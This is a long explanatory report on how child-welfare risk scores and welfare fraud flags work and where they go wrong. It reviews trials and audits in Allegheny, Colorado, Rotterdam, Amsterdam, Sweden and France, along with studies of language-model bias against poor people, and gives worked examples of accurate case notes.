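A risk score often does not assess the report that has just come in. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a Colorado tool that uses several hundred variables about the family's past and none about the current allegation. If a caller credibly reports that a child with no history has been sexually abused, the child can get a low score even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably get a high score even if the new call describes nothing that the law counts as maltreatment.

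*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a similar tool, used in another western county, that also leaves out the current report. Allegheny's first version did the same. The second includes the type of allegation, but only as a category such as "inadequate physical care", not the caller's account. In the nine-year-old's case, versions A and B differ in who sleeps in the home at night. That difference could affect an Allegheny score only if it led the hotline to record a different category, and it could not affect the Colorado score.

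Some files contain an older kind of score, which a caseworker produces by filling in a form. Such scores can have the opposite weakness, because they depend heavily on the caseworker's present impression of the parents. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* re-examines about 2,000 cases from Washington State in which caseworkers rated families on a standard form and wrote narrative notes. The rating for "cooperation with agency" was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating, so a mother who is wary of the agency because it investigated her before could get a worse score. Also, in 27% of the cases where the notes described economic hardship, the caseworker had ticked "no risk" for it on the form.

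An assistant should establish which tool produced a score before explaining the score. If the file does not name the tool, the assistant can report the number and tell the caseworker that its meaning is unknown.

### Whether showing the score protects children

Grimon and Mills ran the most rigorous published test, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers there meet each morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children by household, so teams could see the score for some families and not others. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. To measure harm without relying on the agency's own decisions, Grimon and Mills counted the children's hospital visits throughout the state.

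Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. If the score made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified this index in advance. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials, they added details of their hospital measures in September 2022, six months after the trial ended and just after they received the codebooks. The trial is good evidence that the score did no great damage and fairly good evidence that it helped.

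The reason the score helped is less obvious. The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who did not, without investigating more families overall or high-scoring children more often than before. Their notes also included more discussion of who was in the family and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history and left them more time for the current allegation. If so, workers benefited from having the past summarised rather than from acting on what the score seemed to imply. The researchers also estimate that if the agency had decided by score alone, children would probably have fared worse and it would have investigated Hispanic and low-income families more.

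A newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had a different result. Supervisors of investigations in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, saw a score for some of 4,752 referrals. Seeing the score led to more services and more foster-care placements for the children with the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. The agency later received fewer new reports, possibly because the children were safer, though some of the drop could have come from children no longer living at home.

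The Northampton result also makes the model harder to check later. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron says a high score means the model gives a child a "very high likelihood of being removed two years later". If showing a high score makes removal more likely, the score helps cause the outcome it predicts, and a researcher who later compared scores with removals would find the model more accurate than it was before anyone saw the scores.

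### Racial gaps and poor families

Most research on fairness in these tools is about race. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 discretionary reports made in Allegheny between 2010 and 2019, before and after the county adopted the tool. Before adoption, the county investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about White children. After adoption, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the highest scores, it shrank by 6.0 points, or 65%, probably because the High-Risk Protocol makes investigation the default regardless of the family's race. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, but that estimate is less certain.

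The overall gap in investigations between Black and White families widened again in later years, though the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. Part of the narrowing seems to have come from investigating more White families. The share of reports that screeners turned away and that ended in a removal within six months fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children, which suggests that the tool led to investigations of White families that screeners used to overlook. Those investigations may well have protected children, but investigating more White families does not spare Black families unnecessary investigations.

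The county's own account is more favourable. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives an 83% reduction among the highest-risk reports and a 73% reduction in the removal gap, but both figures come from earlier drafts of the research. The department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) marks a 56% fall in hospitalisation disparities in the Colorado trial as statistically significant. Grimon and Mills have since traced the significance of that result to a software error. They still estimate that the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant.

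A tool can narrow the gap between Black and White families and still treat poor families unfairly. It could treat Black and White families with the same score equally while giving poor families of both races higher scores than their risk warrants. In the trial, children whose families received food assistance had more hospital visits of the kinds that can indicate maltreatment, so some difference in scores may be justified, but we cannot tell from the trial how much.

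Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (2024) is the study that bears most directly on poverty. It covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. These counties used their tools during investigations rather than at the hotline. The most common tool flags any child whose predicted chance of another confirmed finding of maltreatment within a year is above 50%, and a supervisor then reviews the case. Eiermann matched investigations from before and after each county adopted its tool. Confirmed findings fell by about 1% overall, with the decline concentrated among Black, Hispanic and lower-risk children. They rose among poor children generally and among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance.

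The flags may have led supervisors to children whose maltreatment the agency had been missing. Or reviewers may have looked harder at poor families and so found more to write down, which would be visibility bias produced by the tool itself. Eiermann's outcome is an agency decision, so it can't show which explanation is right. But he also found that the tools did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment, which counts against the first explanation, because catching more cases should prevent some repeats. The effects also varied between counties, so it would be a mistake to conclude from his study that every such tool treats poor families more harshly. It would be a bigger mistake to cite the Allegheny results on race as proof that none does.

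### How far workers follow the score

Screeners in Allegheny did not always do what the tool suggested. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced, and found that the screeners' were less racially unequal. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never intended the tool to run without people. They instead compare workers using the tool with workers before they had it. Both findings can be true, because workers may have reduced disparities that the score alone would have produced, and the score may also have reduced disparities in the decisions workers used to make without it.

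For a time, a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to show screeners some incorrect scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe research by De-Arteaga and colleagues which found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, so they must have been checking the scores against something else. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the episode does not show how screeners would respond to a large error.

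Haim and Vaithianathan's study suggests that workers can lose interest in a score over time. Because of a technical constraint, teams in the county they studied could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They analyzed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 and report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some cases to a less intrusive track. Access changed little for high-risk reports, and its effects faded with time.

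This evidence is much weaker than the sample size suggests. The abstract describes comparing mornings and afternoons before and after the tool arrived, but the authors acknowledge later in the paper that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. Their main estimates of the effect on investigations use 6,845 records. Morning teams accepted 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 for both, so the teams or their cases may have differed in other ways.

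The county's screen showed each score with a colour and a label. Reports just inside the red "very high" band were more likely to lead to a formal investigation than nearly identical reports just outside it. The label may have influenced teams more than the underlying probability justified. An assistant that writes "very high risk" when the file has only a number could have the same effect.

People with a stake in these tools carried out much of this research. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who wrote the study of racial gaps with Rittenhouse, disclose that Allegheny County hired them to build its tool, that they still work with the county and that they have interests in a data analytics company. Vaithianathan's research centre also built the tool in the Colorado trial. Grimon and Mills did not build that tool, but they thank Vaithianathan for her support and describe their trial as part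 of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Baron refers to the tool in Northampton as "our model". These ties don't make the results wrong, and a randomised trial with hospital records is hard to bias, but they are a good reason to want more studies by outsiders, particularly on poverty.

### The audit and the county's defence

Gerchick and colleagues' *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit connected with the American Civil Liberties Union, is the most detailed outside criticism of the Allegheny tool. It examines how choices that look technical build values into the tool. As summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, the analysis found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents.

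The developers' report shows several such choices. Somebody had to decide that a household takes the score of its highest-scoring child, that investigation becomes the default above 17, and that having ever used mental health services should count. Data cannot settle these questions. The last choice particularly affects parents with disabilities, because a parent with a long-term mental illness may have years of treatment on record and no way to remove it, even though that treatment may be what keeps the children safe.

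The county generally responds that critics should compare the tool with what came before it rather than with an ideal. Before 2016, Allegheny had no structured risk assessment, and screeners had to make quick decisions from a mass of records with little guidance on how to use them. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, accepts that the data contain biases but told StateScoop that tools like this help workers make "less biased decisions than gut alone". The county also cites an ethical review it commissioned, which found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than earlier methods.

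The two sides are partly answering different questions. A tool can give Black families higher scores on average, as the audit found, and still narrow the racial gap in investigations compared with screeners working without it. The county has the better evidence on whether the gap narrowed. Its defence is a much weaker answer to a poor or disabled parent who objects to a particular input, because narrowing racial gaps on average does not show that counting past treatment is fair or useful.

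In January 2023, the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was looking into the tool. A lawyer had filed a complaint with the department in October 2022 on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. It is unclear whether the inquiry is still open or what came of it.

The tool is still in use in 2026. In a paper published this July, Rittenhouse and colleagues treat the July 2019 version as the most recent. Federal policy has turned in favour of such models. An executive order in November 2025 urged states to use predictive analytics in child welfare, and FREOPP, a think tank, cites a 2026 federal brief that promotes such tools. Assistants are therefore likely to find scores like this in more files.

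### Counting the same reports twice

The Colorado tool gets most of its predictive power from the child's and other household members' past involvement with child protection. Haim and Vaithianathan report the same for the tool they studied. A summary that reads "two prior reports and a high risk score" therefore gives largely the same fact twice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of children with a score of 17 are later removed, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that two earlier reports double the odds of removal, and that the score already includes this effect. A caseworker who sees the 17 and doubles the odds again because of the reports gets 2 to 4, or a 33% chance. If the summary also mentions "a history of agency involvement", and the caseworker treats that as a separate fact and doubles the odds once more, the estimate reaches 50%. The best estimate is still 20%, because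 the score already accounted for the reports.

The repetition can also build up over the years. In Allegheny, a high score makes an investigation the default. That investigation goes on the family's record, which the model can use the next time somebody calls. If the first call was a neighbour's complaint about dirty clothes, a later caseworker may see several entries and a high score that all began with that complaint.

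The score may reflect the existence and category of an earlier report, but not what the caller described. If one of the two closed reports contains a doctor's account of an unexplained bruise, that is new information, and the caseworker should consider it alongside the score. The same is true of the child's hunger this week, at least if the tool ignores the current allegation.

An assistant can also double count by adjusting the score downward. It might notice that both earlier reports ended without findings and suggest that the "real" score is nearer 10. It has no basis for that number, because nobody can work out what the score would be if those reports were missing without knowing the model's weights. And as described earlier, a report without a finding does not show that nothing happened.

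### What 17 out of 20 means in this case

Suppose that the agency's tool resembles the one in Colorado. An accurate note to a caseworker could then read:

> The screening tool gave this household 17 out of 20. The score ranks children by the predicted chance that a court will remove them from home within two years. It relies mainly on past contact with the agency, so it probably already reflects the two earlier reports. It does not include what the school just reported, and it does not show whether either child has been harmed.

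The assistant should not convert a score of 17 out of 20 into an 85% probability. On the Colorado tool's screen, a score of 15 corresponds to a 14% predicted chance of removal and a score of 20 to 48%, so a 17 falls between the two. Even at the top score, slightly more than half of the children are predicted to stay at home. Workers in the trial could see these percentages but seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20, so it is especially useful for an assistant to give the percentage where the tool provides one. If the tool shows only the highest score in the household, the 17 may also belong to the two-year-old rather than the nine-year-old whom the school reported.

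Sometimes the assistant should leave the score out. In both Allegheny and the Colorado county, the tool is for deciding whether to investigate, and the investigators who then visit the family do not have access to it. But the Colorado teams wrote scores in their meeting notes, so an assistant that summarises those notes for an investigator could pass on a number the agency meant to keep out of the next decision. The assistant should follow the agency's rule on who may see the score, or ask before including it if there is no rule.

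In version A, the score of 17 is a reason for the caseworker to read the earlier reports carefully. In version B, the two-year-old would need an adult in the home tonight even if the score were 3.

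## Reading a benefit-fraud flag

Suppose the nine-year-old's mother also receives welfare, and a statistical model at the benefits office has flagged her claim for review. A caseworker there asks an assistant to go through the file. In child protection, a high score may reflect little more than poverty, but poverty can't fully explain this flag, because nearly everyone on welfare is poor. The danger is that the flag singles out the claimants in the deepest difficulty, or those who make honest mistakes. In version A, an adult neighbour sleeps in the home while the mother works. This makes the children safer, but to a benefits office the neighbour could look like a partner she has not declared.

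### What a flag predicts

Fraud depends on intent, but past files rarely record what claimants intended. Developers therefore usually train fraud models on something easier to identify, such as a mistake found in an earlier check.

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, counted mistakes as fraud. It pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child, and for years it used a machine-learning model to choose which of their applications to investigate. It also estimated that parents cheated it of SEK 800 million (about €69 million) a year. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, traces that estimate to a random sample of applications that caseworkers had checked for days paid in error. They found at least one such day in 20.2% of the applications. They did not ask whether the mistakes were deliberate, but the agency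 labelled every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. The agency refused to explain why it chose two, saying that an explanation would help people cheat.

A parent whose child is ill for a week can easily get two days wrong through one misunderstanding. Försäkringskassan (2026) describes benefit crime as intentional or grossly negligent, and a count of days does not measure intent or negligence. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. Prosecutors reported 1,054 outcomes the following year, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Even a police referral was a poor guide to whether a court would find fraud, though some of the other parents may well have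 lied, since intent is hard to prove.

Local offices of the French family benefits agency, CNAF, use a score to choose some of the households they check. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score predicts an overpayment of at least €600 that has lasted at least six months, whatever the cause. In 2024 an earlier version of the score led the offices to carry out 166,000 checks, 7% of which ended in a formal finding of fraud. An assistant that described each of those households as a "suspected fraud case" would have been wrong more than nine times in ten, by the agency's own findings.

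### What Rotterdam's model picked out

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, gives the most detailed inside account of a fraud model. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

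After long negotiations, the city gave the reporters the model and its source code, and accidentally disclosed the training data. The model's 315 inputs include age, neighbourhood, the number of days a person has had financial problems, and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine questions and assigns them a number, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Rotterdam's model adds up the numbers from 500 trees and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

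Rotterdam trained the model on roughly 12,700 people it had already investigated, some chosen at random and others because of an anonymous tip or a campaign aimed at a particular group. About half were labeled "fraud", whereas random checks found some kind of broken rule among only 21% of recipients. The label was also broad. Rotterdam told the reporters that it aimed to find unreported changes in people's finances or living situation before wrong payments mounted up, and a person can fail to report a change without meaning to cheat.

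The data included only 52 recipients under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important input, and the youngest people got the highest scores, so those scores were based on a few dozen cases.

Braun and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. They compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children, which shows who ends up with a high score. They also made two copies of the whole dataset, changed one characteristic for everybody in each copy, and scored both, which shows how much that characteristic contributes to the score.

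People with money problems were more than twice as likely as others to land in the top tenth, which the reporters treated as high risk. When the reporters changed everyone's Dutch from good to poor in the data, people became 2.2 times as likely to land there. Parents were over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of 1.7, but when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from things that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship. The effects also add up. When the reporters turned everyone in the data into a migrant mother, more than a quarter landed in the top tenth, over five times as many as when they turned everyone into a single Dutch man.

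The reporters could not obtain the outcomes of past investigations, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often. Unequal scores alone do not show that the model was flawed, since any model that finds mistakes has to score some people higher than others. But Rotterdam's own evaluation suggests that the model was not very good at finding mistakes, as it was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that figure refers to the share of checks that found something, about 32% of the flagged claimants had broken a rule and the rest had done nothing wrong.

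Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model over-selected certain groups, but never ran it as part of the process. The city stopped using the model in 2021. According to WIRED's reporting, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city later agreed that the model's language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

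A flag from such a model gives a caseworker nothing specific to check. The score could be high because of the claimant's age, her command of Dutch and her debts, combined with hundreds of smaller factors, and none of these is an allegation that she did anything wrong. In *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, Lighthouse Reports reconstructed a cruder tool, a spreadsheet that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades. A high score often led to extra checks and unannounced home visits.

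### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications and picked out some for a closer look. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* follows the project from design to cancellation. Smart Check used only 15 inputs, excluding sex, nationality and ethnic background, and was a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts how the city consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

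The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. These are the results for the first version:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
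| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on applicants without Dutch citizenship by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because their flags were more often mistaken. All four rows correctly describe the same decisions. When problems are more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure, and narrowing one gap can widen another.

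Amsterdam therefore had to choose, and it chose the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. To narrow the gap, it changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave applications with a problem more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise, and it did the opposite for applications without a problem. On the test data, applicants with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and after the correction the two groups were nearly equal. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach and cited its analysis of bias.

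From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had also hoped to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them, but the number of investigations rose and the share that found a problem hardly changed. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

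Nobody has fully explained the result. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. The pilot lasted only three months, and chance may have played some part. The city ran the analyses itself because privacy law kept the reporters from seeing individual records, and it could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier figures.

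Correcting for nationality also widened another gap: full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction increased the difference. This effect showed up before the pilot. An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Each of the first four rows has 100 applicants, who all filled in their forms correctly.

| Applicants with nothing wrong | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
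|---|---|---|
| Dutch, no children | 10 | 10 |
| Dutch, parents | 20 | 35 |
| Not Dutch, no children | 30 | 15 |
| Not Dutch, parents | 30 | 30 |
| **All Dutch** | 30 | 45 |
| **All not Dutch** | 60 | 45 |
| **All without children** | 40 | 25 |
| **All parents** | 50 | 65 |

The gap by nationality disappears. The total number of wrong flags is still 90, but childless foreigners now receive 15 fewer and Dutch parents 15 more. Perhaps the retrained model gives less weight to something common among recent migrants and more to something common in families, such as changes in who lives at an address. An auditor who checked only nationality would see that the gap had closed but miss the increase in wrong flags among Dutch parents.

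Amsterdam measured Smart Check's results by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, but not by debt or any other sign of hardship, so the figures cannot show whether it affected the poorest applicants most. If a file says that a fraud model "has been tested for bias", an assistant should not repeat this as a general assurance. It is more useful to know which groups the agency compared, by which measure, and whether it used old data or tested the model in live use.

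### How suspicion became debt

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the worst damage came after the tax authority had selected people for scrutiny. The benefit covers part of working parents' childcare costs. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The report found that the authority had made parents repay a whole year's benefit when they could not document a small part of their costs, and had treated whole groups of parents as suspects without looking properly at individual cases. Parents it labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence, could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

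The tax authority used a machine-learning model, among other methods, to choose parents for scrutiny. Braun and colleagues note that the extent of the model's role remains unclear, and that critics objected to inputs such as income and whether a parent was a Dutch national. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. But even with a fairer model, the repayment rule would have left a parent with a missing receipt in debt, possibly by tens of thousands of euros.

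Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm without a risk score. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden income while out of work. The government then made the person disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

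Claimants can lose papers for innocent reasons, so an assistant should never treat a missing document as a sign of guilt. When a file contains a debt or a discrepancy, the assistant should redo the calculation before looking for reasons to suspect the claimant of dishonesty.

### Sweden and France in 2026

Försäkringskassan no longer uses its machine-learning model for parents of sick children. The reporters' data cover 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of these, and the rest were chosen at random. Among people who had made no mistake, those who earned less than the median income were more than three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those who earned more. The risk for any one person was small, since the agency investigated only about 6,000 of nearly a million applications. The model's flags were slightly more often correct for people with low incomes than for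 others. The same pattern appeared in Amsterdam, and it lets an agency defend a model as accurate while poorer people face most of the needless investigations.

The agency withdrew the model in the summer of 2025, soon after the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry into it. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closes the case because the agency had stopped using the model and had no current plans to resume. The authority did not decide whether the model was lawful.

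For sickness benefit, the agency has used a simpler tool since October 2025. Fixed rules select people who may have worked while receiving the benefit, and the agency then compares their claims with employers' wage reports. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) acknowledges that a match indicates only a possible wrong payment. This kind of flag is much easier to review than a Rotterdam score because it points to particular wages in a particular period. But those wages may be for work the claimant did before the illness.

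France still uses a statistical score, but replaced its model in January 2026. The old model gave every household receiving these benefits a monthly score between 0 and 1. Those households include 32.3 million people, 13.5 million of them children, according to a court application published by Amnesty International (2024). CNAF trained the new model on 12,000 randomly checked files, which avoids Rotterdam's problem of learning mainly from people already under suspicion. CNAF left out sex, nationality, address, earlier checks and how often people contact the agency.

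The new score still tracks poverty. In the part of the model that covers the period before recent reforms, a household's score rises if it receives minimum-income support or the top-up for low earners, if one partner has no work, and as its total benefits grow. It falls if the household's income is above one and a half times the minimum wage. CNAF says it kept sensitive variables only where the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. That is plausible, since support for low earners depends on regular income declarations, and each declaration is another chance to make a mistake. But a link with mistakes is no reason to think these households are less honest.

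CNAF has also made mistakes less likely by pre-filling income declarations with data from employers and other agencies. Claimants across France have received these forms since March 2025, and CNAF (2026) reports that they approve 96% of them unchanged. If overpayments fall as much as the agency expects, much of what the old score detected was probably claimants' difficulty with the form.

Opponents want the scoring to end. In January 2026, ten more organisations joined a challenge before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net, the digital-rights group leading the case, welcomes the agency's release of the current source code but cites a 2025 internal study that, according to the group, recognised discriminatory effects. In a later filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) explains that the study covered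 both the old and new models. The case was still open that February. In April, the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, objected in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) to excessive checks on certain groups, weak justification for treating them differently, and notices that do not give claimants adequate reasons.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling throughout social security, because it exposes people to investigation for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they did. One alternative is to check people at random. CNAF's ethics working group thinks a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid, according to minutes published by CNAF (2025). Rotterdam's figures give a rough idea of what an agency would lose by switching. A thousand random checks there would have found about 210 broken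 rules, and a thousand checks guided by the model perhaps 315. That gain is real but modest when weighed against years of repeated suspicion for young mothers in debt, and Amsterdam's pilot achieved less. The case for a ban is weaker where a flag rests on a specific mismatch between two records, because the agency is then asking about something that happened.

### Reviewing a flagged claim

The assistant should first say what the flag is based on. If the tool compares records, the assistant can name the two records and the months that were compared. For a model like the French one, the assistant can list the published inputs but should not claim to know which ones affected this household's score unless the file shows it. Often it will have to say that the reason is unknown. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason for a high score, and a caseworker who reads "flagged because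 of irregular earnings" may mistake a guess for a finding. Law on automated decisions may also entitle the claimant to a real explanation.

Suppose the mother's file contains these figures. Her employer recorded wages of €870 for February, €1,140 for March and €910 for April. She declared €870 for March, €1,140 for April and €910 for May. For March alone, she seems to have hidden €270. Over several months there is a simpler explanation, which is that her employer pays a month late and she declares the money when it arrives. The assistant could write:

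> The office's model flagged this claim, but the file does not include the reason. For March, the claimant declared €270 less than her employer recorded. Each amount she declares matches her wages for the month before, so she may be reporting pay when she receives it. If so, she also declared €230 too much for April. Nothing in the file shows that she meant to mislead the office. The next step is to ask her when she gets paid and then recalculate both months.

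The note mentions the €230 because a review should look for underpayments as well as overpayments. In France, underpayments made up a quarter of the money that all checks corrected in 2024, although the score targets only overpayments.

The caseworker can settle most of this with a phone call and a payslip while the payments continue. The file may also contain other innocent explanations, such as a letter sent to an old address, a form in a language the claimant reads badly, or a change she reported by phone that nobody entered. The assistant should look for these before it drafts any question to her, and it should present them as possibilities because it doesn't have enough evidence to say whether she was honest or committed fraud.

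Some files contain evidence of intent. If the claimant had altered a payslip, or had started a job and a week later signed a statement that she had none, the assistant should say so plainly, and her poverty would not change what she did. Repeated errors are harder to judge. The same wrong figure every month for a year may be a deliberate lie or a persistent misunderstanding, and it helps to know whether anyone explained the rule to her. In each case the evidence is what she wrote or did, and it would be just as strong if no model had flagged her.

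The flag adds nothing to that evidence. If the tool raised it because of the wage mismatch, listing both would count one fact twice, as with the child-protection score and the earlier reports. If the tool raised it because she is young and in debt, the flag has no bearing on whether she lied about March. An assistant can use a flag to decide which records to read first, but it should not list the flag as a reason to suspect her.

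The assistant should take the same care with the neighbour in version A. Whether someone who sleeps in the home on work nights counts as a household member depends on the benefit's rules, which may include tests such as shared rent, shared meals or a relationship. The assistant should tell the caseworker which rule applies and which relevant facts are missing from the file, and the caseworker should ask the mother before drawing any conclusion. If the office assumes she has an undeclared partner, she may tell the neighbour to stop coming, which would leave the two children alone at night, as in version B.

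## How language models treat signs of poverty in case material

A risk score or fraud flag takes up one line of a case file, and most of the rest is prose. Training shapes how a model treats details in that prose, such as an unpaid bill or a child in dirty clothes, before anyone gives it instructions. An agency needs to know whether a model is too harsh or too lenient on poor families before trying to correct it.

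No published study appears to have tested child-protection advice by giving a model the same case with and without signs of poverty. The closest design comes from school counselling. Adamczyk (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, keeps the description of a pupil the same and changes only a label, such as "low-income", "middle-class" or "affluent". In a scenario about worrying behaviour, the model rates how urgently the school should step in, whether the pupil's difficulties come from lack of effort or from outside circumstances, and how engaged the parents are. A caseworker might well ask an assistant the same questions about the nine-year-old. Adamczyk also varies how much information the model gets about the pupil, from the label alone to detailed records, which can show whether stereotyping fades when the model has more facts.

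The rest of the evidence comes from less similar tasks, and mostly from models that their developers have since replaced.

### Bias for and against the poor

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, had four language models act as admissions officers for 60 American colleges. They invented 30,000 applicants whose grades, activities and family circumstances were linked roughly as in real life, and sent the models about five million prompts. Three of the models admitted enough people to analyse, and all three favoured poor applicants. When the prompt left out the college's exact acceptance rate, the odds of admission were 1.86 to 5.87 times as high for applicants who qualified for a fee waiver as for applicants with similar academic records who did not. If a model would admit 20% of applicants without a waiver, it would admit between 32% and 59% of those with one.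 Applicants who were the first in their family to go to college had a similar advantage.

Yet the same models slightly preferred applicants from richer neighbourhoods and private schools. The odds of admission rose by 3 to 8% for each step up a five-step scale of neighbourhood income. A model can therefore favour applicants who are explicitly identified as poor and still mark others down a little for a poor address. People relying on the models' written explanations would probably have missed this, because only 5% of the explanations mentioned the ZIP code, while 44% mentioned the fee waiver.

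It is also unclear how asking for an explanation affects the models' decisions. According to the abstract, this strengthens the preference for poor applicants, but in the paper's regression the advantage shrinks. The models reversed more rejections for poor applicants when they had to give reasons, and they often cited hardship as making up for weak grades. All four models (Qwen2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) date from 2024 and were small even then.

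In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave the models descriptions of two ten-year-olds who shared a risk factor for obesity, such as sleeping too little. One child came from a low-income household and the other from a high-income one. The researchers told the models that "all other conditions are equal" and asked which child was at higher risk. Across six topics, the models picked the poorer child in 40 of 42 decisions and called the risk equal in the other two.

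Picking the poorer child may be reasonable, because obesity is more common among poor children and low income can indicate things the prompt left out, such as whether anyone nearby sells fresh food. But if all other conditions really are equal, those are equal too, and much of the reason for picking the poorer child disappears. The equivalent in child protection would be to rate a child at higher risk because the family is poor, despite knowing that the child is fed, clean and supervised.

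Polite wording doesn't show that a model is free of this kind of bias. Wang and colleagues also asked models about one child at a time, without giving the child's income or race. None of the 126 answers contained stigmatising language, but few mentioned causes such as housing or access to food. The best model did so in 39% of its answers and the worst in none, so the advice was mostly about what the family should do differently. When comparing two children, ChatGPT rated a Black child and a white child as equally at risk in all six topics, but in five of them it rated a poorer child as more at risk than a richer one. Training that discourages a model from ranking people by race may do little to stop it from ranking them by income.

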